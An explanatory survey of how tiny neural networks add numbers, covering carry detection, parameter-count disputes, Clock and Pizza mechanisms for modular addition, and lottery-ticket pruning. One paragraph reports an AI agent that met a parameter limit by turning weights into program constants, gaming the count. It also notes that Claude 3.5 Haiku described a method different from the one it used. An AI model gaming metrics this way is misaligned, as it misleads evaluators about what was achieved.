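The school method works from right to left and keeps track of the carry. If a transformer writes the ones digit first, each carry can instead be computed from the digits already in the text. A column produces a carry exactly when its two input digits sum to more than the digit written below them. To see why, call the sum s and the written digit o. If the column produces no carry, o is s, or s + 1 if a carry came in from the right, so s − o is 0 or −1. If it does produce a carry, o is s − 10 or s − 9, so s − o is 10 or 9.

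Here is the rule applied to 25,478 + 13,527 = 39,005:

| Column | Input digits | s | Carry in | Digit written (o) | s − o | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8, 7 | 15 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
| Tens | 7, 2 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 5 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Thousands | 5, 3 | 8 | 1 | 9 | −1 | 0 |
| Ten thousands | 2, 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

A chain of carries can be any length, yet each step needs only the column to the right.

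Ganesan's five-parameter network uses this rule. Its input is the first number written backwards, a 0, the second number written backwards and another 0, followed by the answer digits produced so far. The two digits of a column are therefore 11 places apart, and their answer digit comes 11 places after the second. The position code repeats every 11 places, so all three digits have the same code.

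Suppose the network has just written the tens digit in the example above. One attention head attends to the position code one step ahead, which the two hundreds digits, 4 and 5, share. The other attends to the current token's code, which the tens column shares, so it reads 7, 2 and the 0 just written. This second head outputs (s − o)/3, which is 3 here. Without a carry the value would be 0 or −1/3, so a neuron with a threshold of 1.5 can detect the carry. The two extra 0s in the input ensure that the ones column starts without a carry, and they form an eleventh column for a final carry.

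The network must still turn 4 + 5 + 1 into the digit 0. It represents each digit as an angle, with 36 degrees per unit, so a total of 10 makes a full turn and points the same way as 0. This is addition modulo 10, which is related to the task in the next section.

Many small adders instead detect a carry with two hidden ReLU neurons, which output their total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. One neuron's total is s − o − 1, the other's is s − o − 2, and the network subtracts the second output from the first. If s − o is 9, the result is 8 − 7 = 1, and if it is 10, the result is 9 − 8 = 1. If s − o is 0 or −1, both neurons output 0. The first neuron alone would output 8 for one kind of carry and 9 for the other, which would make the next digit wrong.

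Zarechnev's trained network also has two hidden neurons, which Zarechnev describes as computing thresholds. With only one, it got about 60% of the output tokens right. Ganesan's network needs only one because its neuron has an S-shaped response that flattens at both ends. The number of neurons needed to detect a carry thus depends on the shape of their response, and changing that shape adds no parameters.

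### Other small adders, other methods

The 36-parameter entry on the hand-coded list avoids carrying by storing the sum as a single number instead of separate columns. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that the network multiplies each digit by the right power of ten and adds the results. It then writes the answer from the left, each time choosing the largest digit that fits into what remains. For 47 + 85, the stored number is 132. The network writes 1 for the hundreds, which leaves 32, then 3 for the tens, which leaves 2 for the ones.

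The network weights the digits with ALiBi, an existing technique that lowers attention scores in proportion to distance. Attention weights depend exponentially on scores, so with the right slope, each step further away cuts a digit's weight to a tenth. The drawback is that one activation must hold an 11-digit number. 32-bit arithmetic is precise to about seven digits, so the network needs 64-bit.

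Two very small adders can therefore use unrelated methods, as Adhikari's two name-choosing networks did. A researcher looking inside a large model for a single minimal way to add would need to choose between these methods. The parameter count would be a poor guide because it depends on what is already built into each architecture.

The order of the digits also changes the method. Quirke and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, trained a one-layer transformer to add five-digit numbers and write the highest digit first. Because carries come from the right, this network has to predict them before it writes the digits there. For a middle digit, one head supplies the sum of the current column, a second indicates whether the next column to the right sums to 9 or produces a carry, and a third indicates whether the column after that produces a carry. The neuron layer then combines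 the three.

This mechanism looks only two columns to the right, so it should handle 45 + 55 but fail on 445 + 555, where a carry must pass through two columns that sum to 9. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis, and experiments confirmed it. This is good evidence that they understood the network, since it did well on almost all other sums. Liu's design has the same weakness. A ten-digit adder that worked this way in every column would be right about 96% of the time and would fail the AdderBoard test.

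Ablation supported part of the account. On sums without carries, switching off the head for the current column raised the average error from 0.05 to 3.7, while switching off either of the others raised it only to 0.08. Quirke and Barez believe that the neuron layer has memorized the right digit for each of the 60 combinations of head outputs, but they did not test this. The network uses a different method for the highest digits, which they did not work out.

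Transformers that write the highest digit first can learn to handle long carries. Networks with two or three layers, trained on extra examples of hard cases, have learned sums such as 555555555 + 444444448. The format of the training text still makes a large difference. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, networks trained on sums in the plain format never reached 100% accuracy, and networks needed fewer examples when the training text showed more of the working.

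### From 242 parameters to 57

Zarechnev's network shows how far training can go. It started as another entrant's design with 242 parameters, one layer and a residual stream of six numbers per token. Each row below gives the main change since the row above:

| Parameters | Main change |
|---|---|
| 242 | Starting design, with two attention heads |
| 187 | One matrix produces both queries and keys, with a learned angle between them |
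| 170 | Two numbers describe each digit instead of three |
| 133 | The stream shrinks to five numbers, one head replaces two, and a formula replaces the table of digit codes |
| 100 | A column times a row (10 numbers) replaces a 5 × 5 matrix (25 numbers) |
| 78 | One set of normalization weights replaces three, and one matrix serves for both the head's values and the final output |
| 67 | Position codes become fixed, and queries and keys shrink from five numbers to four |
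| 57 | The matrix with two jobs takes on a third, as the second half of the neuron layer |

Two ideas saved parameters without shrinking any part of the network. One was to replace a table with a formula. Storing two numbers for each of the ten digits would take 20 parameters, but Zarechnev placed the digits at equal intervals along part of a circle, which takes only a radius, a starting angle and a step. The other was *weight tying*, which uses the same numbers in several places. One 2 × 5 matrix in the final network is used in three places but adds only ten parameters.

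Zarechnev often made modest use of interpretability, looking at the trained weights to choose the next cut. In one version the digits could lie on an ellipse, but training had made its two axes equal to within 0.5%, so a circle was enough. In another, one row of the matrix for queries and keys was close to zero, so Zarechnev removed it. The weights were not always a reliable guide. The matrices for the values and the output had a cosine similarity of −0.30 (identical directions score 1), which suggested that using one matrix for both would fail. But when Zarechnev trained a network with that constraint, it learned a different solution that worked.

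Several constraints failed in a larger network and worked in a smaller one. In a 170-parameter network with a stream of six numbers, sharing the normalization weights gave 61.5% accuracy, and replacing the square matrix with a column times a row gave 0.08%. Both worked at 74 parameters with a stream of five numbers. Training needed the constants added to each neuron's total at the larger size but not at the smaller one. Zarechnev concludes that nobody could have planned the path in advance, since every assumption needed retesting at each size. These results also mean that a failed cut does not prove a network is as small as it can be. The narrower stream may not be the only reason the constraints worked, because the number of heads and the digit codes also changed.

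Zarechnev reports that the last cut, which uses one matrix three times, forced the network into a "qualitatively different solution". The evidence in the paper is mostly about normalization weights. In the 67-parameter network, one of the two numbers describing the digit gets about 16 times the weight of the other. In the 57-parameter network, those two get similar weights, and a number that tracks position gets the most. This change in the weights doesn't show that the steps of the calculation changed.

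The paper also gives two conflicting accounts of how the network carries. The introduction argues that a single layer cannot pass carries along through the answer, because the relevant digits do not exist yet, so the network must work out carries from the input digits. A later section says that the smallest network does pass carries along through the answer. The introduction's argument cannot be right for this format, because the ones digit is written first, so when a column needs a carry, the answer digit for the column to its right is already in the text.

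A simple experiment could show which account is correct by letting the network write 5 and 0 in the example above, then changing the 0 to a 9 before it continues. A network that compares s with o will now compute no carry from the tens column and write 9 in the hundreds column, whereas a network that uses only the input digits will still write 0. Until someone reports such a test, the mechanism of the 57-parameter adder is uncertain, even though all its weights are public. In the *MicroAdder* code repository, Zarechnev calls the paper a weekend project, so the inconsistency is forgivable, but it shows that having few parts did not by itself make the mechanism obvious.

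### How large the gap is

Zarechnev calculated that a trained adder needs 1.43 times as many parameters as one with weights set by hand. This ratio compares a trained network of 57 parameters with the largest of three hand-coded adders, which have 36 to 40. Using the ten-parameter entry on the leaderboard instead raises the ratio to 5.7, and using Ganesan's network raises it to 11.4. Smaller networks of either kind could still be found, so the true ratio between the smallest adder that can be trained and the smallest that can exist could be higher or lower than any of these.

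The records also follow different rules. *TinyAdder*, a set of hand-coded networks, acknowledges that its nine-parameter version pushes the rules by generating the digits 0 to 9 with a built-in counting function, so they add nothing to the parameter count. Ganesan gives the previous record as six parameters, which is disputed, or ten by a strict count. The ratio between two records means little if one person counted strictly and the other generously.

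There are still good reasons to expect trained networks to need more parameters than hand-set ones. Zarechnev attributes the extra parameters to normalization weights that training needed, a learned code for the last carry, and carry thresholds that are less sharp than those a person would set. *Building a Minimal Transformer* argues that training is unlikely to find the 36-parameter solution, because its very large output scores would make training unstable and almost nobody trains with 64-bit arithmetic. Training can therefore find some small solutions but probably not others of the same size.

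Training is also less reliable than the record suggests. About one run in ten succeeded at 75 parameters with an earlier training recipe, while all three runs succeeded at 74 parameters with an improved one. For the 57-parameter network, Zarechnev lists only one starting point known to work. A network may need to be much larger to train reliably than to train successfully once, as in Mozer and Smolensky's copying task.

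### What the count leaves out

*Building a Minimal Transformer* gives several parameter totals for almost the same adder. The adder has 95 parameters if every nonzero number in its matrices counts, and 36 if plain copying is not counted. Reusing part of the digit code reduces the count to 28. With a second standard kind of position code, the adder would have about 22 parameters, and without the digit codes, about 12. This range is wider than Zarechnev's estimate of the gap between training and hand-coding.

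Of the things the parameter count leaves out, fixed position codes do the most work. In Zarechnev's network, the tens digits of both inputs and of the answer have the same position code. According to Papailiopoulos, an adder must line up the digits, add them, and pass on the carries. The position codes do much of the lining up before training starts, without adding any parameters. Ganesan's code, which repeats every 11 places, does the same for a different layout.

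Paradigm, an investment firm, set stricter rules for a separate competition. According to its *About the Addition Competition*, entries need the same 99% accuracy, but the parameter count includes frozen weights and most other stored numbers. Zarechnev's network has at least ten frozen numbers, so it would have at least 67 parameters by this count if it stored them in the usual way. The count would still exclude a formula written directly into the program.

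One of Ganesan's agents exploited that kind of omission. Asked to use fewer than five parameters, it produced a network with one by turning the other four weights into constants in the program. The calculation was the same, so the network still added correctly. The agent noted that a reviewer might count these constants as hidden weights, and a stricter count brought the total back to five.

The training examples also contain information that the parameter count doesn't include. Zarechnev's training began with short numbers, and the share of examples with many carries started at 80% and fell steadily to zero. Long carries are very rare in random sums, so this schedule gave the network more practice with them early on. The rules allow this, but it makes "found by a general training method" a weaker claim than it sounds, because someone who already knew how addition works designed the schedule.

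### Counting bits instead of parameters

*Description length* is a measure that covers most of these omissions. It is the number of bits needed to write out the network in an agreed code, plus the number needed to correct its errors on the data:

total length = length of the network + length of the corrections

The first term includes the connections, the shape of each neuron's response and the weights, with simple weights taking fewer bits than complicated ones. A weight therefore takes about the same number of bits whether it is a parameter or a constant in the program. The second term replaces the 99% threshold. If an adder gets 100 sums in 10,000 wrong, identifying them takes about 800 bits, and supplying the right answers takes more. Five weights of 32 bits each take 160 bits. Under this measure, getting the last 1% right would be well worth a few more parameters.

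Lan, Geyer, Chemla and Katzir applied the idea to recurrent networks in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022). They wrote weights as fractions, so that 1/2 takes fewer bits than 0.4973. Because adjusting weights cannot add or remove connections, they used an evolutionary search that made random changes to networks and kept the better ones. The resulting networks learned several tasks that require memory, including binary addition, and were small enough for the researchers to prove them perfectly accurate on inputs of any length. By comparison, AdderBoard checks 10,010 of about 10²⁰ possible sums.

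Recurrent networks suit addition well because they can process one column at a time and keep the carry in memory. Liu guesses that a recurrent network would need fewer than ten parameters for the decimal task. A smaller adder may therefore reflect an architecture that fits the task better rather than a simpler way for transformers to add.

A follow-up also helps explain why training misses the smallest solutions. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied a language in which each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. They set the weights of a recurrent network by hand so that it was always right. These weights were not a minimum of the usual training objective, even with common penalties for complicated weights, so ordinary training would move away from them. They were a minimum when the objective was description length. At least on this task, part of the gap between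 what networks can represent and what training finds comes from the objective, so a better search alone would not close it.

Ranking networks by description length instead of parameter count can also reverse their order, because description length depends on the precision of the weights. The hand-coded adder's 36 parameters take up 2,304 bits at 64 bits each, while Zarechnev's 57 trained parameters take up 1,824 bits at 32 bits each. This comparison is rough, since many hand-set weights are simple numbers with short codes, and trained weights might still work after some rounding.

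Description length makes assumptions explicit but doesn't remove them, because the length depends on the language used to write the description. An adder takes only a few characters in a language with a built-in plus sign. The choice of language makes little relative difference for large systems, but for a five-parameter network it can matter more than anything else.

### How large language models add

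Large language models, by contrast, usually write the highest digit first, and many treat a number of up to three digits as a single token. In a short sum, these models therefore write no separate ones digit to compare with anything, so the rule in Ganesan's network cannot apply.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the answer. Another finds its last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so an estimate of 92 is close enough to pick out 95. There is no separate step for the carry, because the estimate already includes it. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, its reply described the school method of carrying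 the 1.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters add numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add, a model combines the helices of the two inputs into the helix of their sum.

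In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found that a small share of language models' neurons accounts for most of their accuracy on arithmetic. Each of these neurons responds to a simple pattern, such as a result between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of matching answers. The models seem to use many such rules at once rather than a single procedure.

These accounts may be more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads the helix's circle of period 10 would respond to numbers with a particular last digit, and one that reads the straight line would respond to a range of sizes. Each would look like a simple rule if studied alone. The two groups examined some of the same models, but it is still unclear whether the rules are parts of one trigonometric method or whether many of them work independently of it.

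The circle of period 10 is the closest match between the tiny adders and large models. Ganesan's network places digits 36 degrees apart, so that sums wrap around at 10, and large models appear to do something similar for the last digit. Zarechnev's network, however, spaces its digits 7.7 degrees apart, so all ten fit within 69 degrees and a sum of 10 does not return to 0. Ganesan's network and the large models may share a useful method, but the agent that designed Ganesan's network chose the circle on purpose, so the resemblance doesn't show that minimizing parameters leads to what large models learn.

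The single-number method in the 36-parameter adder looks a little like Claude 3.5 Haiku's pathway for rough size, since both track magnitude without a separate carry. But the small adder reads the whole answer from that number, so it needs 11 digits of precision. Claude 3.5 Haiku needs only a rough value because another pathway supplies the last digit. None of the tiny adders described above combines two partial answers.

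For longer sums, the one-layer network of Quirke and Barez may be the closest match to pretrained language models. In those models, a few attention heads in the middle layers control carries, with different heads for carries of different lengths, and the models become less accurate as the numbers grow longer. Quirke and Barez's heads also attend to columns at different distances and fail when a carry must pass through too many columns. Their network was not especially small, but it wrote digits in the same order as the large models, which may matter more than size for finding a similar mechanism.

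Researchers could test whether a large model uses the same carry rule as Ganesan's network. To match that network's conditions, they could train the large model further on sums written backwards, one digit per token, and then change a digit of the answer before the model continues. If the next digit changed as the comparison between s and o predicts, the large model would be using the same rule. If not, the rule would still be one way for a very small transformer to add.

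## Modular addition: how width changes the algorithm

Ganesan's adder places digits on a circle so that a total of 10 returns to 0. *Modular addition* wraps around in the same way. A network receives two numbers, a and b, each from 0 to p − 1, and must output the remainder after dividing a + b by p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, p is 12, and three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Small networks can do this perfectly, and researchers have described two methods they use, the Clock and the Pizza. Which method a network learns depends partly on its width, so shrinking a network may change its method without changing any of its answers.

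The task is popular because it is small and exact. With p = 59 there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers, so researchers can check them all. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token, so it has to learn even the order of the numbers. Networks trained on some of the pairs also show *grokking*: they quickly memorize those pairs, fail on the rest for thousands of training steps, and then start getting them right. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the task canonical because it is easy to define but produces surprisingly complex learning.

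### Adding angles: the Clock

The Clock places each number a at the angle wa on a circle, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the *frequency*, which sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. An ordinary clock face has k = 1. The network stores each angle as its cosine and sine, and two school formulas add the angles:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

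The network then gives every possible answer c a score:

score(c) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is at the same angle as a + b. Wrapping around needs no extra step, because a full turn returns to the same angle.

For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the angles are 300 and 90 degrees, with cosines 0.5 and 0 and sines −0.87 and 1. The formulas give a cosine of 0.87 and a sine of 0.5 for the sum, which is the point at 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 0 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

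*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reported this method in a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, trained on 30% of the pairs for p = 113. The network relied almost entirely on five frequencies, and the formula above, summed over those five, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

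The network needs several frequencies because a single frequency places the 113 numbers on one circle, where neighbouring answers score almost the same. The five frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each arranges the numbers differently, so numbers that are close together on one circle are far apart on another. If the five frequencies count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

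This understanding also helped explain grokking. Nanda and colleagues measured the five frequencies during training and saw the mechanism grow gradually while accuracy on new pairs was still poor. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) removed what the network had memorized. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes grokking as the controlled setting in which researchers have demonstrated this kind of measurement most completely.

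### Adding points: the Pizza

The Clock has to multiply cosines and sines. Attention can help because it multiplies values by weights that depend on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) removed that help by fixing the attention of a one-layer transformer so that it always weighted both numbers equally. The network still learned to add perfectly for p = 59, but by a different method.

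The Pizza places the numbers on a circle too, then takes the midpoint between them:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the disc into slices. The line is at half the angle of the answer, so the network has to double the angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, one active when the number is positive and the other when it is negative. The resulting score is roughly

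score(c) = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The last part is the Clock's score. The part before it depends on how far apart a and b are, and shrinks all the scores when they are nearly opposite.

For 10 + 3, the midpoint is at (0.25, 0.07), 15 degrees past 12 o'clock and only 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock, as before. The version with absolute values gives about 27 degrees, which is still closest to 1 o'clock. The right answer scores 0.13 higher than its neighbours in the Clock, but only about 0.03 higher in the Pizza.

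| Sum | Answer | Hours between the two numbers | Clock's score for the answer | Pizza's score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

A single Pizza cannot add two numbers that are opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10. When p is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. Networks avoid this problem by using several frequencies, each with its own circle. When Zhong and colleagues reduced their fixed-attention network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%.

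### Changing the width

Two measurements distinguish the methods. *Distance irrelevance* compares the variation in the right answer's score among pairs of numbers that are equally far apart with the variation among all pairs. It is low for the Pizza, where distance explains most of the variation. *Gradient symmetricity* measures how similarly a score responds to small changes in the positions of the two numbers. It is close to 1 for the Pizza, which uses only their midpoint. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and 0.99, and an ordinary transformer scored 0.85 and 0.33. The Pizza formula also explained 99% of the variation in the scores from each of the fixed-attention network's three main circles, compared with 75% for the Clock formula.

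Zhong and colleagues then trained many one-layer transformers with widths from 32 to 512. They also varied an *attention rate* from 0 (fixed attention) to 1 (ordinary attention). At a width of 128, networks switched sharply from the Pizza to the Clock as the attention rate rose. Wider networks switched at a higher rate, and the boundary between the methods was almost a straight line on a plot of width against attention rate. So at some intermediate rates, narrow networks tended to learn the Clock and wide ones the Pizza. Every network in this comparison got all the held-out sums right.

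The researchers suggest that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable but helps attention less, since each attention weight remains a single number. Most of their networks with ordinary attention learned the Clock. To find one that learned the Pizza, they increased the width to 1,024 and needed several tries.

This is a serious problem for anyone who shrinks a network to understand it. Suppose a researcher starts with a wide network that uses the Pizza and trains narrower ones until accuracy drops. The narrowest network with perfect accuracy may use the Clock. The researcher could describe that network correctly and still be wrong about the wide one, for example by predicting that the wide network is equally confident about 7 + 6 and 10 + 3.

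Zhong and colleagues trained a new network at each width, so they did not show that pruning a Pizza network would turn it into a Clock. The number of neurons grew with the width, so either could have caused the change in algorithm. Some networks also fell between the two methods and may have combined them.

The comparison also left out most networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, placed the numbers on clear enough circles to qualify. Some of the excluded networks may also have been ordinary circular networks. The test required each of the four main directions in the embeddings to follow a single frequency, so a network whose circles were mixed across those directions would fail it.

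### A single algorithm behind both

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a large modular problem into smaller ones. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the two remainders are enough to identify it.

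Each list is a *coset*, a set of numbers that count as equal in the smaller problem. A neuron can represent a coset with a wave. For p = 8, a neuron with frequency 2 centred on 0 supports only the answers 0 and 4, both at full strength, so it picks out a coset exactly. For p = 7, which is prime, the same wave supports 0 with strength 1 and both 3 and 4 with strength 0.62. McCracken and colleagues call the set {3, 0, 4} an *approximate coset*. Its members are neighbours when counting round the circle in steps of 4, since 3 + 4 wraps to 0 and 0 + 4 is 4.

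A second frequency gives a different approximate coset, and adding the two leaves one clear winner:

| Answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support at frequency 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Support at frequency 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Total | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 | 0.40 |

McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable lead grows only as the logarithm of p. Suppose a network picks m frequencies at random, and the right answer should lead every other answer by more than a share δ of its own score. This happens with probability at least ρ if

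m > (2 ln p − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a lead of one tenth when p is 59, and 12 are enough when p is a million. In trained networks with learned embeddings, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with p. The networks also tended to use exact cosets when they existed, as with p = 66, which is good evidence for the comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem.

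The claim that all the networks share an algorithm is weaker than it sounds. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of approximate cosets is so broad that any neuron that follows a wave fits their theorem. The informative finding is therefore that first-layer neurons follow simple waves across many architectures and training settings. Given that finding, the Clock and the Pizza must count as versions of the same algorithm under this definition.

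### How few neurons and frequencies are enough

The size of the smallest network depends on the function each neuron applies to its total, as it did for detecting carries. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, proved that two hidden neurons are enough for any p if each outputs the sine of its total. One neuron can output the sine of the combined angle, and the other can output its cosine by shifting the angle a quarter turn. The Clock's final step then finds the answer.

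A single ReLU neuron cannot compute modular addition, as Memana (2026) notes in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*. The neuron multiplies one list of output weights by one number, so the same answer gets the highest score whenever the neuron is active. Adding constants to the scores would not help, because the answers would then take the top score in a fixed order as the neuron's output rose. Raising the input a by 1 would have to move every answer on by one place without changing that order, which is impossible because the last answer wraps around to 0.

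However, three ReLU neurons are enough if constants are allowed. One outputs s = a + b. The other two, with totals of s − (p − 1) and s − p, work like the carry detectors in many of the small adders. The first of these outputs minus the second is 1 if the sum has reached p and 0 if it hasn't. Subtracting p times this difference from s gives the remainder r. If each answer c then gets the score 2cr − c², r scores highest. For 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, the neurons output 13, 2 and 1, so r is 13 − 12 × (2 − 1) = 1.

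The smallest such networks that can represent modular addition therefore have two or three hidden neurons. The three-neuron solution uses neither the Clock nor the Pizza algorithm, and it contains no circles or frequencies. Someone who found this network first and used it as a guide to the transformers that Nanda and colleagues studied would be searching for the wrong mechanism.

Trained networks are much larger. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons for p = 97, and they averaged 99.98% accuracy on new pairs. Swaroop also built networks of the same width by hand from waves with random starting points. These were only 94% to 98% accurate, depending on the shape of the waves, so the waves in trained networks are better arranged than random ones. The width of 256 is a weak upper limit on the smallest trainable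 width, because Swaroop was not looking for the smallest network and trained on only 30% of the pairs.

Solutions that do use circles need only one frequency in principle. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that enough ReLU neurons with random starting points and any chosen nonzero frequencies almost always give the right answer, even if every neuron has the same frequency. But with p = 59 and one frequency, the second-highest score would be only about 0.6% below the right answer's. McCracken and colleagues found that networks rarely learn single-frequency solutions. They do not establish how many neurons each frequency needs, which they consider a hard problem.

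Trained networks usually use more frequencies than they need. Those with learned embeddings typically use three to seven. He et al. trained a network without learned embeddings, with 512 neurons for p = 23, and it used all 11 available frequencies. Each neuron gave a noisy signal, but the noise cancelled when the outputs of many neurons with the same frequency were combined. This mechanism depends on having spare neurons, so a minimal network could not use it.

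Small networks can also be messier. McCracken and colleagues found that neurons in narrower networks more often mixed a second frequency into their main one, and that a single wave described neurons better as the width increased. Memana proved that training a network with one neuron can end with the neuron permanently switched off and its weights spread equally over all frequencies. Memana also points out that the theorem explaining why wide networks tend to learn clean waves assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons, or 384 for p = 97. In modular addition, the larger network can therefore be easier to describe, as Simon and colleagues would expect.

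### A dispute about facts or about levels

The disagreement is partly factual. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock does not occur naturally in trained networks. They downloaded the ordinary transformer that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and found that, for the frequency they examined, the totals its neurons receive formed the same disc as in the Pizza. They then trained 703 networks of each design and found that fixed and ordinary attention produced very similar patterns of neuron activity.

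This is strong evidence against a pure Clock, in which the network would finish adding the angles before its neurons act. The evidence that the two kinds of network are the same is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues repeated the two earlier measurements, found that neither always distinguished the networks, and concluded that the networks were very close. Yet the statistical distance between fixed and ordinary attention was 0.78 on gradient symmetricity, compared with 1.35 between the two most different designs in the study. On distance irrelevance it was only 0.21, compared with 1.25. They also found that a few neurons in the ordinary transformers contained the multiplied waves that the Clock predicts.

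Most plausibly, attention adds some Clock-like multiplication to a method that is mostly the Pizza, in an amount that varies between networks. If so, the sharp boundary that Zhong and colleagues drew may separate different mixtures rather than two distinct algorithms. The later study did not vary the width, so it did not test their main result about width. Training hundreds of networks at each width and applying both sets of measurements would show whether the mechanism changes abruptly or gradually as width changes.

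The rest of the dispute is about how much two networks must have in common to count as using the same algorithm. Both groups agree that these networks put numbers on circles, use a handful of frequencies and choose the answer on which the frequencies agree. If that is enough, a narrow network is a good guide to a wide one, but it may not be if the networks must also combine the two numbers in the same way.

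The two descriptions support different predictions. The Pizza formula implies that rounding a network's weights should damage sums of nearly opposite numbers first, since their scores are already low. The approximate Chinese remainder account does not predict this, but it does predict how many frequencies a network will need as p grows, which neither the Clock nor the Pizza formula does.

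## Lottery tickets: small networks found inside large ones

Pruning a large network seems a safer way to get a small one than training a narrower network, because the small network starts out as part of the large one. In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin found that such a part can also learn the task by itself if its weights are reset to their original random values. They called it a *winning ticket*. Later studies suggest that tickets keep much of what the large network learned, though not always in the same neurons. But removing weights can also create abilities that training never put there, so a small part that works is not always evidence about the large network.

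### The hypothesis and the procedure

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can learn the task equally well and equally fast from those same weights. To state this exactly, let θ₀ be the starting weights, and let the *mask* m be a list with a 1 for every weight to keep and a 0 for every weight to remove. Suppose the full network reaches its lowest error on held-back examples after j training steps, with test accuracy a. The masked network starts from m × θ₀ (each weight times its entry in the mask) and reaches its lowest error after j′ steps, with accuracy a′. The hypothesis says that for some mask with far fewer ones than zeros,

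j′ ≤ j and a′ ≥ a

Frankle and Carbin found such masks by *iterative magnitude pruning*:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. In each layer, remove the 20% of the remaining weights that are closest to zero.
4. Reset the surviving weights to their saved values.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

After n rounds, a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the weights is left. Their first network, which recognized handwritten digits, had hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons and about 266,000 weights:

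| Rounds | Weights left | Number of weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51.2% | 136,000 | Learns faster than the full network and is more accurate |
| 7 | 21.0% | 56,000 | Learns fastest, reaching its lowest error 38% sooner |
| 9 | 13.4% | 36,000 | Most accurate, by just over 0.3 percentage points |
| 15 | 3.5% | 9,400 | About as fast and as accurate as the full network |

(The published percentages are about 0.1 points higher, because Frankle and Carbin pruned the output layer at half the rate.)

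Frankle and Carbin also pruned three networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights that sorted small photographs into ten classes. Tickets from these networks learned up to 3.5 times faster than the originals and were up to 3.5 percentage points more accurate. All three networks still exceeded their original accuracy when pruned to little more than 2% of their weights. Frankle and Carbin wanted to reduce the computation needed for training, so they did not work out how the digit network's last 9,400 weights recognize digits.

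A control experiment that kept the mask but drew new random weights showed that the connections were not enough by themselves. With 21% of the weights left, the digit ticket reached its lowest error 2.5 times faster than the same connections with new weights, and was half a percentage point more accurate. The ticket stayed as accurate as the full network until about 3% of the weights were left, while the networks with new weights became less accurate than the full network at about 21%.

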